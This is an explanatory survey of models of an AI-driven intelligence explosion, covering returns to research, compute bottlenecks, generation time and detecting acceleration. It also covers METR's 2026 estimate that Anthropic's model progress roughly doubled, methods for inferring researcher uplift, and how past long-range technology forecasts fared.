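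*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two versions of its model gave different results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

Without a good measurement, both sides argue from what they know about research. The amount of compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude. If ρ were strongly negative, one of these two inputs should have become a hard bottleneck, but neither did. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Researchers with more time to think can also design each experiment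 more carefully.

The strongest reply is that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and the same computers can run fewer of those as models grow. Some improvements also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. With training compute fixed at 100, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect. Past progress does look biased towards large scale. But developers' compute kept growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that work with fixed compute. The bias might weaken if they started looking.

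Bottlenecks other than compute could also limit the pace. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples, which would make early gains a poor guide to later ones. If AI improves only some of the processes involved in training a model, the others limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law, so what looks like the start of an explosion may be only a short burst of progress.

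In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Even with a bottleneck, the pace might not be manageable. If software progress were capped at thirty times its old speed, a decade's worth of progress would still take only four months.

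### Simulations with more than one loop

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to simulate an entire AI takeoff. In his model, spending, chips and software grow together while AI takes over a rising share of the tasks in research and the wider economy. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He made that estimate before companies had real experience of AI doing research, so it is mainly of historical interest.

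Later models differ in which feedback loops they include. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts after AI has automated AI research, holds compute constant and simulates only software progress, to which it attributes half of recent AI progress. The AI Futures Model, built by Kokotajlo's group, takes a similar approach. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds loops through other kinds of research and through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation that automates software research fully and other sectors by 5%, the model reaches a singularity, meaning a vertical asymptote, within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if automation advances fast enough.

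These durations measure different things. Davidson's three years is the time between two levels of automation, Chan's seventeen months is the time from full automation to a tenfold speedup, and the six years is the time to an asymptote. The economic loops can support growth even when *r* is below 1 for software alone, but they work more slowly because they require building factories and power stations.

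### Generation time

The pace also depends on how long each round of growth takes, which the returns ratio leaves out. In Fermi's reactor, the few late neutrons greatly slowed growth without changing *k*, because they lengthened the average round of the reaction. Ord calls the equivalent for AI the generation time, meaning the time from one AI system to the better one it helps build.

The standard equation leaves out generation time, which is the time a developer needs to train an improved system and put it to work. It assumes that each improvement immediately helps to find the next one. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a staircase, and the vertical asymptote disappears as long as every step takes the same amount of time. Only a finite number of steps fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite.

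Growth in discrete generations can still be very fast. Suppose each generation adds the square of the current level, a rule that would reach infinity in a finite time if growth were continuous. Starting from 1, the next five levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each generation takes three months, the system reaches the last of these levels in fifteen months. This is faster than exponential growth because the percentage gain rises each time, but the level never becomes infinite.

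Growth reaches an asymptote only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers run on chips whose speed they keep doubling, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Generation times can also shrink towards zero without producing an asymptote. Times of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, continuing as 12/*n*, do this because their sum grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, growth will reach the asymptote even if each generation adds only a fixed amount, or a slowly falling one.

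A falling doubling time doesn't show that generation time is falling. If each new system is a bigger improvement than the last, the doubling time can approach zero while every generation still takes three months. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues, it still doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

Ord thinks generation time probably has a floor. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but such changes eventually stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same. Improving a model's main training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. If there is a floor, a takeoff might begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens each generation, settle into a much faster exponential when generation time stops falling, and finally level off. The pace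 of that faster exponential would depend on where the floor is, which nobody knows.

Li and colleagues reach a matching result with a smooth equation. They let research labour depend on software as it was a fixed time *D* earlier, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on software as it is now. Writing *B* for A^β and *C* for a constant, the model becomes

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r

During any stretch of length *D*, the right-hand side depends only on values from the previous stretch, which are finite, so *B* can't reach infinity. If *r* is above 1, the logarithm of *A* eventually grows by a factor of *r* every *D*. With a delay of three months and *r* at 1.386, that logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. The delay also slows finite gains. With the table's starting rate, a numerical solution gives about 33 months for a thousandfold gain, compared with 15.5 months without the delay.

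### Chance, and how late an acceleration shows

Even someone who knew *r* exactly couldn't predict the date of the asymptote, because discoveries come at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues model this by letting improvements arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε. Each one multiplies software quality by 1 + *h*, where *h* is the size of the improvement. In this model, an explosion is certain when *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Chance affects only the date, and the effect is much larger if progress comes in big steps.

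In this model, uncertainty about when an explosion will end shrinks in absolute terms as the date gets closer, but not relative to the time left. This is because each improvement restarts the same process from a higher level, with every waiting time shortened by the same factor. If each improvement doubles software quality and *r* is 1.386, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times the doubling time. That range is 10 to 32 months when software doubles every 4.5 months, and 2 to 7 months when it doubles every month.

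An institution that takes twelve months to prepare a response, and needs a 95% chance of having it ready in time, therefore has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Li and colleagues' illustration starts at 4.5 months, so an institution that began preparing then would have less than a 95% chance of being ready in time.

Forecasters don't know *r*, and that uncertainty can make the average wait infinite. Ignoring chance, the time to the asymptote is 1/(ε × g₀), which is about 17 months at ε = 0.39 but nearly 140 years at ε = 0.0039. If values of *r* just above 1 are at all plausible, the average is infinite, even for someone who is certain that *r* is above 1. Values of ε between 0.01 and 0.02 are about half as likely as values between 0.02 and 0.04, but the waits are twice as long, so the two ranges add about the same amount to the average. The range from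 0.005 to 0.01 adds that amount again, as does each smaller range made by halving, so the total grows without limit.

A mean date for an intelligence explosion is therefore close to meaningless, though medians and probabilities still make sense. If *r* is above 1, the distribution that Li and colleagues fitted to the interval in Chan's paper gives a median wait of 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

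Li and colleagues also ask how soon anyone could tell that progress was accelerating. They give their observer every advantage. The observer knows the initial rate of improvements, sees the exact time of each one, and knows how much the rate would rise after each improvement if an explosion were under way. The observer then decides once between steady and accelerating progress, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. For small improvements the number needed is about

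n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

and ℓ (ell) is approximately the proportional rise in the rate after each improvement. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many improvements. The table gives their exact results for *r* = 1.386, with the same starting rate as before and all times in months.

| Each improvement raises quality by | Mean time to the asymptote (90% range) | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Mean time until then | Mean time left |
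| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16.7 (15.5–17.9) | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 (13.4–21.0) | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 19.0 (9.7–31.9) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 25.2 (6.9–57.0) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An ideal observer can detect the acceleration with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small improvements, but only when the explosion is nearly over if it consists of a few large ones. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because *h* has no direct counterpart in the data. Real observers would also do worse than the ideal one, since they see papers and product releases, and it can take time to learn whether a result is sound. For example, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and a day later its repository had three fewer because of a sign error.

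### What the equations cannot show

In most of these models *A* stands for efficiency, so a rise in *A* means the same computers can run more AI researchers. Ord says this describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter. Modelling intelligence itself is harder, because it has no agreed scale. The ratings of chess programs, for example, have risen roughly in a straight line, but a rating is the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the odds have grown exponentially. Some measures can even reach infinity harmlessly. A system whose average time between mistakes goes to infinity has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

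An explosion in efficiency might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy, and the feedback loop requires only the first kind. AI could become extraordinarily good at tasks with a clear score, such as optimizing code or proving theorems, while its judgement in messier work improved slowly. They think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

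Measuring *r* also can't settle how a takeoff will end. In the standard model *r* is constant, so its present value determines everything that follows. But Ord shows that if the curve can take other shapes, the returns over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because slow growth at one stage can give way to faster growth later, or the reverse. Physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1, but the equations don't specify the level of ability at which this will happen.

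The equations also don't predict when AI will take over the research, which abilities will come first or what people will do in the meantime. Human decisions already affect the inputs. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and nobody could have predicted that from the exponents above.

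## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Every waiting time in the growth equations is inversely proportional to the starting growth rate. A forecaster who has the right returns ratio but thinks software is improving twice as fast as it is will expect every later event in half the time it will take. A forecast therefore has to start with an estimate of the current pace, and in late 2026 well-informed people looking at the same company disagree about that pace by a factor of two.

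The progress multiplier is how many times faster overall AI progress is than in a stated earlier period. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI help. Someone who codes five times faster may still wait as long as before for a training run to finish, so a large labour uplift can go with a small progress multiplier.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the progress multiplier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies let it use their models for free, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

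Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR made its estimate. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they also saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models.

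Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4.

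METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny notes that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a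 job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic similarly estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, the threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa recounts that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

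### How test scores become a slope

The Epoch index combines benchmark scores using a statistical model like those that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model has an ability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then receive comparable ratings even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

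Suppose *a* is 0.1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model ten points better scores 73%. A model 40 points above the benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2%, and ten more points raise its score to only 99.3%, a gain that a few incorrectly marked questions could hide. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are now close to the 100% ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

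A ratio of slopes also requires a point to mean the same thing all along the scale. Doubling every score would leave the ratio unchanged, but stretching only the upper end of the scale would raise it. The spacing between scores depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR got its range of 1.1 to 2.9 by varying that assumption, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The 95% interval is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

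Dating the change in slope is harder still. A company produces only a few leading models a year, and the result depends heavily on where an analyst puts the bend. Anthropic published two estimates in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model until then. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The higher ratio reflects little more than the jump from one model to the next.

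The effect of AI help also takes time to appear. Researchers who get a better assistant today may use it to improve a training method, but the improvement shows up only in a model finished months later. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter guesses that the delay is three to six months for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. If so, any AI help that contributed to a bend in October 2025 must have begun by about the middle of that year.

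### A steeper line, a single jump or a late start

The index scores can be explained in more than one way. The public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Their scores raise the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump could still explain part of the rise. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. On this view, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently.

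*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread that includes a comment on METR's findings, suggests that reasoning models, rather than AI help, may explain the speedup. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers so that a model learns to work through a problem before replying. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that acceleration to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores show no speedup in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so it may have gained from the same advance a year later.

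This explanation would also help account for the lower ratio of 1.4 across all developers, because OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier period. METR suggests the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If reasoning training caused the bend, Anthropic's progress now follows a steeper straight line, and there is no particular reason to expect it to steepen again. Better models should bring further acceleration if AI help caused the bend. METR favours AI help as the explanation, but its reasons are redacted.

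Even with all the evidence, people could disagree about how much of the speedup to credit to AI. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling labour alone would have multiplied progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so labour accounts for a little under half of the increase.

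The distinction between speedup from AI and speedup from extra compute matters for a forecast, even if the company bought the compute because AI made it worth having. A better model can speed up thousands of researchers on the day they get it, while more experiments require more chips, which the company has to buy or take from other work.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate that AI has sped them up perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted material. Her estimate assumes, among other things, that the pace has doubled and that AI caused the doubling.

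The next assumption is that only software progress sped up. Effective compute is software quality times training compute, so their growth rates, measured in doublings per year, add together. If software supplied a share *s* of the old growth and training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total requires software progress to speed up by a factor of

1 + 1/s

The factor is 3 if software supplied half the growth and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. It would be 4 if software had supplied only a third. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

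Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute stays on its old path, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speedup, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9 times.

This step would change most if experiments were a tighter bottleneck than Cotra's rule assumes. The rule is the special case ρ = 0 of the formula that combined labour and compute in the growth models, and it implies that a threefold speedup in software needs an uplift of 9. The required uplift rises to about 12 if ρ is −0.2 and about 42 if ρ is −0.5. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic put the uplift needed to double the pace at about 40. If experimental compute has also grown faster than before, as Tadepalli argues, the required uplift can be much smaller, because tripling both inputs would triple the speed.

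The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who move faster use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need a growing uplift to keep up the new pace. Suppose software quality normally triples each year and β is 1. After four months at twice the usual rate, software is 1.44 times as good as it would have been, and the next improvement is 1.44 times as hard. Combined research input must be 2 × 1.44 = 2.88 times its usual level, so the labour uplift must be 2.88², or 8.3, up from 4 at the start. After eight months it must be about 17. Cotra's own adjustment raises the estimate from 4–9 to about 10, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

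The starting assumption also matters a great deal. The table applies Cotra's method to different readings of METR's evidence, assuming that software supplied half of earlier progress and leaving out the adjustment for harder ideas. AI's share is the fraction of the increase in pace that is due to AI, so a pace of 1.9 with an 80% share gives an AI multiplier of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also interpret METR's estimates as a multiplier of about 1.7 due to AI.

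| Overall pace | AI's share of the increase | Pace due to AI alone | Speedup in software | Labour uplift needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.32 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.90 | 3.6 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 | 2.44 | 6.0 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 9.0 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 2.44 | 3.88 | 15.1 |

To show how large a tenfold uplift is, Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, thinking, reading and talking ten times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar test for a fourfold uplift. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who work four times as fast without any AI. The post says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were then helping that much.

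Cotra finds it encouraging that Anthropic's staff now report an uplift of about 12 times. That number comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and Brinsa writes that METR treated it as very loose evidence. How useful it is depends on whether people can judge how much AI speeds them up.

### Timing people at work

In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

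Random assignment separated the effect of AI from differences between the tasks. But the trial covered only a few people, who used early-2025 tools on mature code they already understood. AI researchers had roughly the same tools while preparing the models of late 2025, so the slowdown fits METR's view that something other than AI caused much of the early acceleration at Anthropic.

METR (2026) reported new data in February on how AI affects software developers. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought these estimates probably understated the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, leaving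 them out lowers the estimated speedup.

METR's latest design avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

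This pilot compares two generations of AI, so it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because anyone can measure whether a script runs faster. Anthropic uses a similar test, in which Claude speeds up code that trains a small model. Mythos Preview sped up the code about 52-fold, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold. Neither test measures how much faster someone can choose a worthwhile research question with AI.

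Surveys cover more kinds of work, but they also rely on self-assessment. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This gap could arise if people spend some of the time they save on work that was not worth doing before. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when the programmers in the trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

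Anthropic's 4-times figure, which made the feedback loop's product about 0.56, came from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. Anthropic believed the true uplift was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

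### Counting code and discoveries

Records of people's output don't depend on their memory. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the code does work that nobody would have attempted before. In April, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, work the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

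METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the increase in code nevertheless implies an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone, provided that each line is as good as before. Others at METR disagree. A standard formula shows how such an inference can work. If coding has a weight of one-third in research and people still spend the same fraction of their time on it, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), which is 2. With a weight of one-half, the uplift is 2.8.

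The amount of code is also evidence about bottlenecks. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instantaneous coding could then only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise rules out such a strict bottleneck unless much of the additional code is worth little. One reader of Kwa's post describes something like this on their team, which can test more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

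Researchers can also look for faster progress in public results. METR's *Notes* describe an August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush that uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to test whether language models have raised the discovery rate. The analysis doesn't depend on a company's permission, and it measures finished results, which matter more than how busy people feel.

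A change in the rate of discovery is hard to interpret. In the first weeks of a security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. A count of vulnerabilities would rise sharply, but partly because the project applied a great deal of computing power to a backlog of old bugs. If the count stayed flat, AI might still be helping, since the remaining problems may be harder. Public records also leave out the discoveries that matter most for the pace of AI, because companies keep their best training methods secret.

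### Why the same pace leads to different dates

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But we can't predict how quickly the pace will rise from the absence of an obvious bottleneck or from a single measurement of how much AI speeds up research.

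Lifland and colleagues, who have since moved their forecasts earlier, get different dates from different methods. They estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, defined as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. When they require their full model to match a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026, its median date is February 2027. Also requiring a multiplier of 1.2 in May moves the date later, because the two values together imply slower growth than the model would otherwise assume. Extending the trend in staff's self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. All these methods assume that AI help caused most of the acceleration.

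Allowing for other causes widens the range much further. The index is now rising by about 29 points a year. The table shows how many years it would take to reach milestones at two invented distances above today's best model, since nobody knows how many points separate today's models from any important milestone.

| What happens to the pace | Years to gain 58 points | Years to gain 116 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
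| It falls back to the rate before October 2025 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| It stays at 29 points a year | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| It doubles every six months | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The first row could happen if a one-off advance caused the acceleration and its effects run out. The second could happen if Anthropic's rate of improvement has permanently increased, as OpenAI's may have in 2024. The third requires the speedup from AI's help with research to compound. Over the next six months, the best model would gain about 8 points in the first case, 14.5 in the second and 21 in the third. The scores could begin to show which case is right by mid-2027, if the benchmarks are still hard enough to register the gains and Anthropic lets outsiders see its unreleased models again.

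## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

Extending today's AI trends over several years is a form of long-range technology forecasting, which people have done for well over a century. Researchers who graded old collections of such forecasts mostly found that between a third and a half were right. The share judged right depends heavily on the grading rule, and forecasters have been better at predicting what would happen than when.

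### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. The experts scored each forecast from 1 to 5, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant the prediction made the expert wonder what the authors were thinking. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

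That rule can misrepresent the judges' views. A forecast could pass even if half the panel thought it hadn't come true, because four scores of 1 and four of 3 average 2. It could also fail even if seven of the eight judges thought it had come true, because seven scores of 2 and one of 3 average 2.125. The judges agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

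Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than 45%, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They called a second list of "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser takes this to mean probabilities between 17% and 83%, which would put each innovation on the main list above 83%. He concludes that the two men were hugely overconfident, although they also denied in their book that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

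The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright asks whether Moore's Law made computing more predictable than the rest. The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone extrapolating from the historical pace of progress in 1966 would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. He suspects that electronics has led people to exaggerate how fast everything else is changing.

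AI is a computing technology, so Albright's 80% is encouraging for people who forecast its capabilities. But many predictions about a takeoff concern its consequences for weapons, medicine or the economy. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that Americans of that period were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that accuracy also varied by field, from 18% for housing to 78% for the most predictable field.

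### Whether and when

The largest of these studies, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), considers separately whether a predicted event happened and when. Mullins collected 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from 16 documents, including United Nations population projections, NASA studies and Kahn and Wiener's book. Researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of them. Mullins dropped 12 whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years and analysed the other 423.

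A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the 423 events, 236 (56%) had happened by the time of the study, but only 152 (36%) had happened within that margin. The table gives the results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare.

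| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Happened on time | Average error in years, if it happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending trends in data | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 |
| Extending trends by judgement | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 |

Extending trends looks much more accurate than asking experts, but the two methods were applied to different subjects. Half of the trend forecasts were UN projections of urban and rural population, which changes slowly. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, and some of its predictions are hard to interpret. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

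*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same firm, covered only technology. It found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's results agree with the second finding but not the first.

Three of Mullins's conclusions are weaker than they look:

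- **Every method beat guessing.** Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, and expert opinion managed 17%. The statistical test only looked for methods that were clearly worse than guessing. Failing to find any doesn't show that they were all better.
- **Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.** Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened. The other 44% were late or never happened at all, so forecasters who expected change too soon look better than they should.
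- **Long forecasts were as accurate as shorter ones.** The success rate was 34% at ten years and 37% beyond twenty. But the allowance grows with the length of the forecast, from three years either way at ten years to nine years either way at thirty.

This allowance for error is too generous for a fast takeoff. A ten-year forecast of full automation of AI research would still count as a success if automation came three years early, but the tenfold speedup in the illustration by Chan and his co-authors takes only seventeen months.

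### How the grader changes the score

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made hundreds of predictions about technology with target dates, and several people have graded them. His supporters credit him with 86% accuracy. The programmer Dan Luu checked a list of predictions cited by one of those supporters and found that 4 of the 59 he could rate (7%) were right. Readers of the forum LessWrong graded two other sets, both from a book published in 1999. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* summarizes their results, and Luu recalculates the results for the second set.

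| Who graded | Predictions | How they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil's supporters | 147 made since the 1990s | Right, or wrong by only a year or two | 86% right |
| LessWrong readers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | All ratings pooled | About as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false |
| LessWrong readers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | All ratings pooled | 12% true, 52% false |
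| Luu, using the 2020 ratings | The same 105 | Average rating of each prediction | 3% true, 30% false |
| Luu | 59 from an online list | As written, including the date | 7% right |

Luu objects to pooling the ratings because readers could skip predictions, so some predictions counted more than others. He averages the ratings for each prediction instead, which reduces the share rated true from 12% to 3% and the share rated false from 52% to 30%. When several people rate a prediction, one dissenter is enough to pull the average away from either end of the scale, so the 3% is partly a result of the method too.

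Luu's own 7% comes from holding Kurzweil to his dates. Kurzweil expected telephones to translate speech in the early 2000s, and Luu marks this wrong because it was still hopeless in 2010. Phones can translate speech now, so the prediction would have helped someone preparing for the technology, but a business planning to sell it in 2005 would have failed. The list also leaves out one of Kurzweil's successes, a 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000.

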